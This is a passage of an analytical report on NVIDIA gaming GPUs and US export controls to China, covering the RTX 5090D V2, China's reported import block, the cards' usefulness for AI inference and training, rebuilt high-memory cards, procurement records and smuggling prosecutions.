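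Khan blamed the smaller memory for the losses in the AI tests. Slower memory is a more likely cause, because a model that does not fit on a card usually slows down by far more than 10 percent. The 25 percent cut in bandwidth would slow text generation by at most 25 percent, and the tests probably also included work that depends on arithmetic speed, such as reading the prompt.

Models that need between 24 and 32 gigabytes of memory fit on an RTX 5090D but not on a V2, so V2 users have to compress them further, split them across two cards or keep part of them in the PC's much slower main memory. The image generator FLUX.dev only just fits at 16 bits. Adding cards is a poor solution for these models because the cards have to exchange data over PCI Express.

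Workshops can reverse the cut in memory capacity. Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2* mentioned reports that AI companies were having V2 cards refitted with 48 gigabytes, more than the original RTX 5090 has. Unlike a leaked driver, this takes work on every card. Doubling the memory on the same 12 channels would not increase bandwidth, so that cut would remain.

The V2 had the same list price as the RTX 5090D, the card it replaced. In practice it was cheaper, because shops had been charging well above list price for the older card. Khan put the difference at $500 to $550.

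### Who is to blame for designing to a threshold

In December 2023, weeks before the RTX 4090D went on sale, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit and the chip still let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day," PC Gamer reported.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's threat to restrict chips redesigned around the limits had some precedent. NVIDIA had designed two data-center chips, the A800 and H800, to fit the 2022 export limits, and BIS restricted both a year later. But the RTX 4090D remained legal to export to China for the rest of her time in office. The RTX 5090D was sold there for only a few months before the next administration stopped it with a license requirement aimed mainly at the H20.

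The case for NVIDIA is that a company has to know what it may sell, and once a threshold is published, the most attractive legal product is usually one just below it. The RTX 4090D has 98 percent of the permitted TPP and the RTX 5090D has 99 percent. The 5090D V2 has 96 percent of the reported bandwidth limit. If a card with 98 percent of the permitted TPP is dangerous, the threshold is too high, and BIS can lower it rather than expect NVIDIA to obey a limit that nobody has set.

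Raimondo's complaint is stronger as a criticism of what the rule measures. Total processing performance (TPP) counts only arithmetic speed, so NVIDIA could cut the RTX 5090D's AI speed by 29 percent and keep all the memory and bandwidth that made the card useful for running language models. The redesign met the rule but did little to prevent the use that worried her.

Keeping the limit secret did not prevent redesigns either. BIS never published the bandwidth requirement of April 2025, but NVIDIA had to know the limit to comply, and NVIDIA had a new card on sale four months later. BIS could instead reserve the right to ban any card designed to fit a limit. That would discourage redesigns, but companies would no longer know in advance what they could sell.

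In practice, a regulator wants a redesigned card to be much worse for AI but still good for games. By that standard, the V2's memory cut worked better than the RTX 4090D's core cut. In Expreview's tests, each cut slowed language models or other AI work by about 10 percent, but the memory cut slowed games by only 1 or 2 percent, compared with 5 or 6 percent for the core cut. The smaller memory also prevented some models from running on the V2, at least until someone refitted the card.

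### Whether China barred the V2

In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs had added the V2 to a list of banned goods on May 15, while NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Beijing with President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* noted that the newspaper cited a document and two people familiar with the matter. The Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC separately reported that Chinese board makers had received notices from customs. But The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* noted that customs had published no formal notice and given no reason.

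Colorful, a Chinese board partner, then contradicted these reports while showing a new version of the V2 at Computex, a trade fair in Taiwan. Mujtaba (2026) asked the company about the ban for *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, and it replied that it was still making and selling the card and that China had made no such decision.

These accounts conflict less than they seem. An import block would not stop a company from selling cards already in the country or building more with chips it had in stock, so Colorful could have been making and selling the V2 after May 15 even if the block was real. Colorful's statement that there had been no decision is harder to reconcile with the reports. The company was well placed to know, but it was also promoting the card at the time. The document seen by the Financial Times and the separate report from HKEPC make an unpublished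 import restriction more likely than not. There is much less evidence of a ban on sales.

The motive is also disputed. In *Second best not good enough, says China*, Peddie called the move incoherent because NVIDIA had already made the card unsuitable for serious AI work and blocking it would not help Chinese chipmakers. Expreview's results do not support his first reason, since a card that loses 10 percent of its speed on language models is still useful for them. The Next Web reported that AI companies had been buying the V2 because they could not get better NVIDIA chips, and that Beijing had told its largest AI companies to stop buying other NVIDIA processors, including the H20. If so, blocking the V2 removed another alternative to Chinese chips.

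It is unclear whether Chinese shops can still restock the card. Global Trade Alert's *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the restriction as in force with no end date, but it relies on the same press reports and was last updated on May 22. The Russian review in August shows that at least one V2 had reached a tester abroad, but this is little evidence about supplies in China. Asking board partners about recent deliveries would be a better check than looking at shop stock, because cards on the shelves could have arrived before May 15.

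## Judging what gaming cards can do in AI work

Total processing performance (TPP), the arithmetic score in the export rules, is a poor guide to how useful a gaming card is for AI because it ignores memory and the links between cards. One gaming card can run or fine-tune a mid-sized language model, and about a hundred can train a small one from scratch for a few thousand dollars. Training a leading model would take many thousands of cards, which would lose much of their speed communicating with one another.

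### Running a model on one card

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough memory can run the models. The table shows how much memory the weights of two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba take up at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. The last three columns give the most precise format that fits on an RTX 4090 (24 GB), an RTX 5090 (32 GB) and a rebuilt card with 48 GB.

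| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 24 GB card | 32 GB card | 48 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 16 bits | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | 4 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | None | None | 4 bits |
| Qwen3-235B | 470 GB | 235 GB | 118 GB | None | None | None |

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are unlikely to be the strongest that a card can run in late 2026, but a newer model with the same number of weights needs about the same memory. The largest open models are far too big for one card. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would need at least eleven RTX 5090s at 4 bits per weight.

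A card also needs memory for the conversation, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. For Qwen3-32B, these take about a quarter of a megabyte per token. At 8 bits, the model's weights would fill an RTX 5090, so the table lists 4 bits for that card. At 4 bits, an RTX 4090 has about 8 GB left over, enough for roughly 30,000 tokens.

Rounding the weights can make a model slightly worse. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-14B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 84.1 percent at 16 bits to 80.7 percent at 8 bits. A short round of fine-tuning at 8 bits brought the score back to 83.9 percent.

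When Qwen3-32B runs at 4 bits for a single user, the GPU has to read 16 GB of weights for each token. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the model to 63 tokens a second on an RTX 4090, 112 on an RTX 5090 and 209 on an H100. Real speeds are lower, but even half the RTX 4090's limit is faster than most people read.

Some models are much faster because they use only part of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has about 21 billion weights but uses only 3.6 billion for each token. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes around 11 GB, and an RTX 4090 reads only 1.8 GB per token, which raises the limit to 560 tokens a second.

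Gaming cards are less suited to serving many people at once. A server can read the weights once and use them to compute a token for every user, so arithmetic eventually becomes the limit. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 64 billion for Qwen3-32B. At 165 trillion operations a second, an RTX 4090 could produce about 2,600 tokens a second in total, enough to serve some 40 users at the single-user speed. But those users would share the 8 GB left for conversations, which allows each only about 750 tokens. An H100 running the same model has 64 GB left, eight times as much, although its total memory is only 3.3 times as large. A company can free up memory by spreading the model across several gaming cards, but it then pays for more cards and has to move data between them.

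### Why TPP overstates training speed

TPP overstates a gaming card's usefulness for training by a factor of about two. A running total in the standard 16-bit format has only about 11 significant bits, so adding 1 to 2,048 still gives 2,048. Training therefore normally keeps the totals in 32 bits, and recent GeForce cards run at half speed when they do this.

*Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) measured this effect. An RTX 4090 reached 358 trillion operations a second with 16-bit totals and 179 trillion with 32-bit totals. The A100, an older data-center GPU, slowed only from 311 trillion to 303 trillion.

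The RTX 5090 has the same limit. NVIDIA rates the card at 209.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 419 trillion on 8-bit numbers, both with 32-bit totals. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which cites these figures, calls the limit artificial because the card's Tensor Cores can run twice as fast.

The limit doesn't lower a card's TPP, because BIS counts the highest score. At the speeds used in training, the RTX 5090 would score 3,352 instead of 6,704 and the RTX 4090's score would also halve, while the H100 would keep its full score. The number of gaming cards that equal one H100 therefore depends on the job:

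| Basis of comparison | RTX 4090s per H100 | RTX 5090s per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Training arithmetic (16-bit, with 32-bit totals) | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Memory capacity | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The second row is the one to use for estimating how much training a stock of cards could do. The bandwidth row is a better guide to how well a card would run a chatbot for one user.

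### Training and fine-tuning on one card

Training takes much more memory than inference. The usual method needs 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its correction, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the adjustments. At that rate, an RTX 4090 can hold a model of only 1.5 billion weights. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with 8 billion weights needs 128 GB, and the intermediate results need additional memory.

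Software can work around a gaming card's limited memory by keeping most of the data in the PC's main memory and copying it to the card one layer at a time. Schultheis and Alistarh used this method to train a 7-billion-weight model on a mid-range gaming card with 16 GB. On an RTX 4090, the same model ran at 4,300 tokens a second, using 61 percent of the card's peak arithmetic speed. The largest model they could fit on the RTX 4090 had 14 billion weights and ran at 2,000 tokens a second.

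At 4,300 tokens a second, one card can fine-tune a language model on 10 million tokens in less than 40 minutes. Training a model from scratch on a trillion tokens, a typical amount for a small modern model, would take the card more than seven years. One card is therefore practical for adapting an existing language model, but not for making a competitive one.

Image generators can be small enough to train from scratch on one gaming card. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes a text-to-image model trained on a single RTX 4090 in 149 hours for about $49. The card ran the same training steps almost twice as fast as an A40, an older data-center GPU with twice the memory. The A40's extra memory made no difference because the job needed only about 15 GB.

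### How cards share a model

Engineers have three main ways to divide training among cards. In data parallelism, each card has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. In pipeline parallelism, each card holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next card. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across all the cards, which then have to combine partial results several times per layer.

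The amount of traffic differs greatly. Suppose eight cards train Qwen3-32B in steps of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The model has 64 layers and passes 5,120 numbers per token from each layer to the next, so one layer's output for one sequence takes up 42 megabytes at 16 bits per number.

- With pipeline parallelism, a card sends that amount forward once and a correction of the same size back once.
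- With tensor parallelism, the cards combine results of that size four times per layer, or 256 times per sequence.
- With data parallelism, the cards combine 64 GB of corrections, but only once per step.

The table shows how long this traffic takes. For the RTX 5090s, it uses speeds that Luo, Cui and colleagues measured inside an eight-card server with NVIDIA's standard software, which sends data between gaming cards through the computer's main memory. One card could send 31.5 GB/s to another, but the rate fell to 14.75 GB/s when all eight combined results. The H100 column uses NVLink's advertised speed of 450 GB/s in each direction, which somewhat favors the H100.

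| Seconds per training step | Eight RTX 5090s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, at peak 16-bit speed | 240 | 51 |
| Traffic with tensor parallelism | 652 | 21 |
| Traffic with data parallelism | 7.6 | 0.25 |
| Traffic with pipeline parallelism | 1.4 | 0.1 |

With tensor parallelism, the RTX 5090s would spend nearly three times as long exchanging data as computing. If data exchange and computation can't overlap, the H100 server would finish each step about 12 times as fast, even though its arithmetic is only 4.7 times as fast.

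Data parallelism appears to need little communication in the table, but in its simple form every card must hold the whole model, and training Qwen3-32B takes 512 GB of memory. Each card could instead hold a share of the model and fetch the rest from the others for every layer, but this adds a lot of traffic. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a popular program of this kind spent about 70 percent of its training time on communication on gaming-card servers.

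That leaves pipeline parallelism, which suits slow links but leaves cards idle. The last card waits for the first results to reach it, and the first card later waits for corrections to come back. With S cards and M batches per step, the simplest schedules leave each card idle for (S − 1)/(M + S − 1) of the time. For eight cards, that is 47 percent with 8 batches and 10 percent with 64. Uneven layers add to the idle time because the other cards must wait for the slowest one.

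Skilled engineers have trained large models on data-center GPUs despite slow links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when it trained DeepSeek-V3 because the links between its GPUs were slower than usual. Those links were still much faster than PCI Express, and each GPU had far more memory than a gaming card.

### Measured results from servers and clusters

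Schultheis and Alistarh trained models of up to 32 billion weights on a workstation with four RTX 4090s. The largest trained at 3,400 tokens a second, using 51 percent of the cards' peak speed. Four L40S cards, a data-center model, reached 4,200. The L40S's lead should have been larger, but those cards seem to have slowed down to stay within their heat or power limits. These were speed tests. At 3,400 tokens a second, a full training run of a trillion tokens would take about nine years.

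Luo, Gao and colleagues built RoundPipe, an improved form of pipeline parallelism. It keeps the model in the server's main memory and sends each piece of work to the next card in turn, so no card is tied to a slow layer. On eight RTX 4090s, it was 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the best existing software at training models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. It could also fine-tune Qwen3-235B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. That job used about 750 GB of main memory, far more than a gaming PC has.

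The RTX 4090 server reached at least 76 percent of the speed of eight A800s, the version of the A100 that NVIDIA made for China, and rented for $2.32 an hour, compared with $8.16 for the A800s. This comparison favors the gaming cards because the A800s were running older software. Switching to RoundPipe made the A800s up to 47 percent faster, with the largest gains on the larger models. The A800 is also two generations behind the newest data-center GPUs.

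The most complete test of a gaming-card cluster was the training of Puro-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights. Luo, Cui and colleagues trained it from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, starting with 24 RTX 5090s and later using 96. Each server held eight cards, and a fast data-center network connected the servers. They combined data and pipeline parallelism, avoided tensor parallelism, and did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits. The final run took 17.6 days and cost about $6,900, and the model was nearly as good as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024.

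With 24 cards, each card sustained 238 trillion operations a second, or 73 percent of its peak for that mix of formats. With 96 cards, the rate per card fell to 192 trillion, about 59 percent of peak, so four times as many cards did only 3.2 times as much work. The links between the cards were faster than NVIDIA's standard software allows, so an ordinary cluster would probably do worse.

The $6,900 is harder to compare with other training costs because it covers the final run but not failed attempts, experiments or salaries. Luo, Cui and colleagues calculated that an RTX 5090 provides about 2.7 times as much training arithmetic per dollar as an H200, using $0.31 an hour for the gaming card and $4.00 for the H200. But the $0.31 is their own hardware and electricity cost spread over five years, while the $4.00 is a rental price that includes the provider's profit. The real advantage is probably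 smaller, though this difference in accounting is unlikely to explain all of it.

IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. It based its view of the speed penalty on published research and interviews with experts in distributed computing. The 2025 figure looks too low. In training arithmetic alone, an H100 is 4.7 times as fast as an RTX 5090, and NVIDIA's newer B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. The slow links between gaming cards would widen the gap for a large model. IAPS was probably right that the gap would grow, since data-center GPUs were improving faster and their makers have a commercial reason to keep gaming cards less useful for AI.

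Puro-2B also allows a best-case estimate for a much larger run. GPT-4 took an estimated 1,200 times as many operations to train. If 10,000 RTX 5090s each sustained 192 trillion operations a second, they would finish a run of that size in about four months. They would almost certainly be slower, because the speed per card already fell by a fifth between 24 and 96 cards, and a model of GPT-4's size would have to be split across many more cards than one with 2 billion weights. IAPS nevertheless thought a large Chinese stockpile could replicate GPT-4 quickly. A determined state might manage it, but leading models are now far ahead of GPT-4.

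### Training over the internet

If thousands of separate owners could train a model together, nobody would need to gather the cards in one place. Slow home internet connections make this difficult. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, and training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism at that speed would take 5,000 years.

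Low-communication training gets around this by exchanging data less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the participants combine their changes, and the resulting model is only slightly worse. Participants can also compress the changes by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest ones. The table shows three of the biggest runs.

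| Run | Weights | Tokens | Hardware | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 82% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants at a time, each expected to have at least eight B200s | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed machines, mostly with gaming cards, plus the organiser's own | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of rated speed |

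The two largest completed models in the table were trained on data-center GPUs. In these cases, training "over the internet" meant linking several well-equipped server rooms, so their success is weak evidence about gaming PCs.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each participant train for 20 minutes and then spend about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, compressed by a factor of more than 146. Their model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Size alone doesn't guarantee such a result. In the same comparison, Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model also trained over the internet, scored below the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests.

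The 94.5 percent figure accounts only for time lost to waiting. Training separate copies of the model also makes each operation less useful, because the copies diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data center to produce the same model.

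Owners of gaming PCs could not simply join a run like Covenant-72B, because each participant has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per weight, holding it would take 36 RTX 5090s.

Pluralis-8B avoided this problem with pipeline parallelism. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages, and each machine held only one. Sending the results for a single sequence over a 200-megabit connection would have taken more than three seconds, so they designed the model to produce results that could be compressed about a hundredfold. Machines with the same stage trained independently and averaged a small random share of their weights in the background. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run.

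This is the best demonstration so far that scattered gaming cards can train a language model, but it was a small one. The network processed about 170,000 tokens a second, or 4.2 for each trillion operations its machines were rated to perform. Their combined rated speed equalled that of about 41 H100s, but at 63 percent efficiency the network did the work of about 26, slightly more than three standard eight-GPU servers. The network also relied on the organiser, Pluralis Research, whose own machines handled the first and last stages and part of every stage in between.

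Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than leading models. Covenant-72B did not narrow the gap much, since its roughly 5 × 10²³ operations fell within the range Epoch AI had already counted. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that internet runs would catch up this decade, mainly because it expected organisers to struggle to gather enough hardware. It was more optimistic about bandwidth, because developers had yet to combine many of the known ways to reduce its use.

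Reinforcement learning may suit scattered cards better than ordinary training does. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the developers adjust the weights to make good answers more likely. Most of the work is generating the answers (inference), which each machine can do alone. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-weight model, and the machines generating answers supplied four times as much computing power as those doing the training. A gaming card that can hold the model could generate answers over a home connection if it can download each new version of the weights in time.

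### Which uses are practical

| Use | Gaming cards needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model of up to about 32 billion weights for one user | 1 | Practical |
| Serving many users | Several or more | Practical for smaller models and short conversations |
| Fine-tuning a model of up to about 14 billion weights | 1 | Practical |
| Fine-tuning a model of about 235 billion weights | 8, in a server with about 750 GB of main memory | Practical for a skilled team |
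| Training a 2-billion-weight language model from scratch | 24 to 96 | Practical, in weeks |
| Training an 8-billion-weight model over the internet | Hundreds | Possible but inefficient |
| Training a leading model from scratch | Many thousands | Not practical on current evidence |

The uses in the first and third rows are the hardest to govern through hardware, because they need only one card and no fast links. They also depend on models that other companies trained in data centers and then published. As those models improve, a card someone already owns becomes more useful, and neither a TPP threshold nor a limit on linking cards would prevent that.

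## How gaming cards are rebuilt and diverted for AI use in China

Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards for AI work, usually with more memory or a cooler that fits a server. There is good evidence that Chinese organisations use gaming cards for AI, but much less evidence of how many they use. Many of the best-known figures on chip smuggling cover only data-center GPUs or do not separate them from gaming cards.

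### The rebuilt cards

| Card | Memory after rebuilding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 with a server-style cooler | 24 GB, unchanged | Reported since late 2023 |
| RTX 4090 with more memory | 48 GB, up from 24 | On sale |
| RTX 4080 with more memory | 32 GB, up from 16 | Widely on sale by August 2026 |
| RTX 5080 with more memory | 32 GB, up from 16 | Reported by September 2026 |
| RTX 5090 with a server-style cooler | 32 GB, unchanged | Shown in a leaked video, October 2026 |
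| RTX 5090 with more memory | 96 GB, up from 32 | Advertised online, but doubtful |

The first rebuilt RTX 4090s were more compact but kept their original memory. Windows Central's *Chinese GPU recycling factories have a workaround* reported in late 2023 that a factory was moving the card's processor and memory chips to a smaller circuit board with a blower-style cooler that takes up two expansion slots. An ordinary RTX 4090 can take up four, so the change lets a buyer fit about twice as many cards into the same space. The report relied on one forum user's visit to one factory, which was weak evidence, but later reports describe the same practice.

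Other workshops add memory. In *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the hardware reviewers at Gamers Nexus met independent repairers in China who salvaged parts from broken cards and built versions with more memory than NVIDIA's own. *GeForce RTX 5090 с 96 ГБ памяти начали продавать в Китае* (Dexter, 2026) mentions the 48 GB RTX 4090 and a 32 GB RTX 5080 as earlier examples of such cards. Niederste-Berg reports in *Modding der GeForce RTX 4080* that Chinese sellers now offer large numbers of RTX 4080s with 32 GB.

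The 32 GB RTX 5080 is the most awkward of these cards for export controls, because NVIDIA can legally sell the standard version in China. Once a workshop has doubled its memory, the card can hold the same models as an RTX 5090, although it runs them more slowly. The controls don't cover the rebuilt card either, because they don't limit memory capacity.

The 96 GB RTX 5090 may not be a real product. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* reported a listing at under $4,000, or 65 percent of the price of a standard RTX 5090. Gerke's *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht* questioned both the price and the specifications. The capacity is possible, since NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card uses the same chip and has 96 GB. But that card has sold for as much as $13,250 in the United States, and a workshop that bought an RTX 5090 for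 about $6,000 and tripled its memory would lose money selling it for $4,000. The listing could be a mistake, bait or a fraud.

Fraud is a risk in this market. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) describes a card whose processor was a piece of plastic marked with a production date in 2030.

There is little evidence about how reliable rebuilt cards are, even genuine ones. Their chips may have run hot for years before a workshop removed them and soldered them to new boards, and NVIDIA has not tested the rebuilt cards. A company buying hundreds of cards faces less risk than someone buying one, because it can test a sample first and keep spares.

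### What the extra memory is worth

Doubling an RTX 4090's memory lets a buyer run larger models or use fewer cards, though it doesn't make the processor faster. The weights of Qwen3-235B take up 118 GB at 4 bits each, so holding them requires five standard cards or three rebuilt ones. With fewer cards, the buyer needs fewer servers and moves less data over slow PCI Express links.

For a company serving many users, doubling a card's memory can more than double the space available for conversations. With Qwen3-32B at 4 bits, a rebuilt RTX 4090 has 32 GB free for conversations instead of 8 GB, so forty people sharing it could each have a conversation of about 3,000 tokens instead of 750. A rebuilt card still can't match an H100, but the extra memory removes one of the main reasons to avoid gaming cards in a commercial service.

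### Evidence from workshops and traders

Few gamers have any use for 48 GB of memory or a cooler designed for tightly packed servers, so the trade in rebuilt cards is good evidence of professional demand. AI is the most likely source of that demand, although some buyers may want the cards for work such as 3D rendering.

The Gamers Nexus investigation is the best first-hand account. Its reporters booked 20 days of hotels in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews with middlemen, repairers and users. They also interviewed a Chinese national in the United States who bought graphics cards and sent their processors to Chinese companies, which broke US export law. They found that people in China treated the trade as an ordinary market, and they cautioned that the repair shops were not necessarily involved in smuggling.

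Gamers Nexus valued the black market for high-end AI GPUs in general at billions of dollars a year, so its figure can't be used as an estimate of the trade in gaming cards. Interviews of this kind can show that a trade exists and how its participants see it, but the people who agree to talk are not a representative sample.

The most striking estimate of scale, from October 2026, is that Chinese factories were converting thousands of RTX 5090s a day. It comes from a Tom's Hardware report, summarised in Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), about a leaked video in which workers moved the cards' processors and memory to server-style cards. Even 2,000 a day would use up 60,000 cards a month, or about $510 million worth at $8,500 each, the price of the cheapest board partners' versions by then. Tom's Hardware also reported that NVIDIA had halted production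 and that US shops had almost none left, so factories could not keep up that rate for long without a very large stockpile. The video is decent evidence that factories convert RTX 5090s in bulk, but a poor basis for estimating how many are converted nationwide.

*China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report in which several traders said that Chinese customers were buying a wider range of NVIDIA hardware, including gaming processors that workshops can modify for AI. Their account fits the other evidence, though traders have an interest in overstating demand.

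### Procurement records

Chinese universities and public bodies publish some of their tenders and contracts. These records are more specific than videos and interviews because they often name the buyer and the product. Three research organisations have searched them: C4ADS (a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks), WireScreen (which sells data on Chinese companies) and Exovera. The table separates the two kinds of hardware in the records that mention gaming cards.

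| Buyer | Gaming cards | Data-center hardware | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Maritime University | 10 RTX 4090s | 2 A800s | Tender, not yet awarded |
| Tsinghua University, November 2025 to May 2026 | RTX 5090s, number not public | A100s and H100s, number not public | Contracts awarded |
| A Chinese military logistics department, January 2025 | "4090 Services" | H100s | Notice of intent to buy |
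| A planned computing hub in Urumqi | 12,000 RTX 4090s | More than 8,000 H200s; 4,500 servers with Huawei Ascend 910C chips | Tender |

The first row comes from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). The university wanted the hardware to control a container terminal remotely. Ten gaming cards would be a modest purchase, typical of a laboratory that runs or fine-tunes models.

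The Tsinghua contracts, which WireScreen identified, are better evidence of diversion because they name the RTX 5090. Chinese shops sold the RTX 4090 legally until late 2023, so a university can still buy one from old stock without anyone having broken US law, but the RTX 5090 has been above the export-control threshold since its launch. Somebody probably diverted the cards, unless BIS allowed the exports or the contracts used "RTX 5090" loosely to mean the Chinese RTX 5090D.

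The military notice is harder to interpret because Exovera translates the item as "4090 Services", which could mean servers containing RTX 4090s or rented time on them.

The Urumqi project is by far the largest. According to a news report in the LexisNexis database, the developer issued a tender for a hub in the far western region of Xinjiang. Gaming cards would make up about 60 percent of the hub's NVIDIA processors but provide only about 20 percent of their training compute, since it takes six RTX 4090s to match one H200. The tender lists what the developer hoped to buy, so it does not prove that 12,000 cards ever arrived. It does show that at least one developer considered gaming cards worth having in a large data center alongside much better chips.

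The September 2026 study from C4ADS (2026) is broader but tells us less about gaming cards. It reports three main figures:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
- Traders diverted 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.
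- Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose owners may have ties to China, imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2022 and 2025.

C4ADS's summary doesn't separate gaming cards from data-center GPUs in any of these figures. The 56 chips averaged about $30,000 each, roughly ten times the price of an RTX 4090, so data-center GPUs must account for most of that money. The Megaspeed figure covers everything the company imported, and C4ADS does not present all of it as diverted.

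C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in the available documents. It also found that buyers often bundled restricted GPUs into large orders for many products, where they are harder to spot. Gaming cards would be especially easy to miss in such orders, since they cost less and many are legal.

Military buyers seem to ask mainly for data-center GPUs. Costello (2026), writing for WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found that the A100, H100, A800 and H800 kept appearing. But the study was about advanced AI accelerators, so it may have left out purchases of gaming cards.

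### The Earthmade case and other prosecutions

On October 1, 2026, US agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced a three-count indictment accusing him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. Prosecutors have yet to prove the allegations in court.

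According to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), prosecutors allege that Lui and others bought controlled servers in 2023 and 2024, gave the manufacturers false documents about the final customers, and sent the servers to China through countries including Malaysia and Singapore. They say Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. The charges are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. The two conspiracy charges each carry a maximum sentence of 20 years.

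The case drew PC owners' attention because Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*, reported that it involved the RTX 5090 and RTX 4090, both gaming cards. Neither IANS nor Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, breaks down the $300 million by type of chip, but two details suggest that gaming cards were a small part of it.

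In the only transaction that IANS describes, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. Eight RTX 4090s would have cost about $21,600 even at the inflated price of $2,700 per card, so the servers almost certainly contained data-center GPUs.

The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, after the period in which prosecutors say Earthmade bought and shipped the servers, so it can't have been in any server that left in 2023 or 2024. The indictment may mention the card as an example of a controlled product or in connection with later dealings. Either way, the $300 million doesn't measure the trade in gaming cards. The share that involved RTX 4090s is unknown and was probably small.

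Other prosecutions fit this pattern. In the November 2025 *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent Fox (2025) accused Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, of joining a conspiracy to export A100, H100 and H200 data center products. The complaint alleges that a Houston company involved in the scheme bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs. In March 2026, the Department of Justice charged three people over a scheme in which a company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025.

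Prosecutions are a biased sample, though. Investigators have more reason to pursue a company that orders hundreds of servers than someone who sends a few graphics cards at a time. One smuggler in the Gamers Nexus investigation drove around the western United States with GPU testing equipment in his car. Businesses of that size could be common and still almost never appear in court records.

### Black-market prices

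Buyers have paid well above normal prices for both gaming and data-center hardware. The table compares reported prices with launch prices for gaming cards and with US selling prices for the other products.

| Product | Date | Reported price | Normal price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | Late 2023 | Up to $2,700 in China | $1,599 | 1.7 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming), board partners' versions | October 2026 | From $8,500 | $1,999 | 4.3 |
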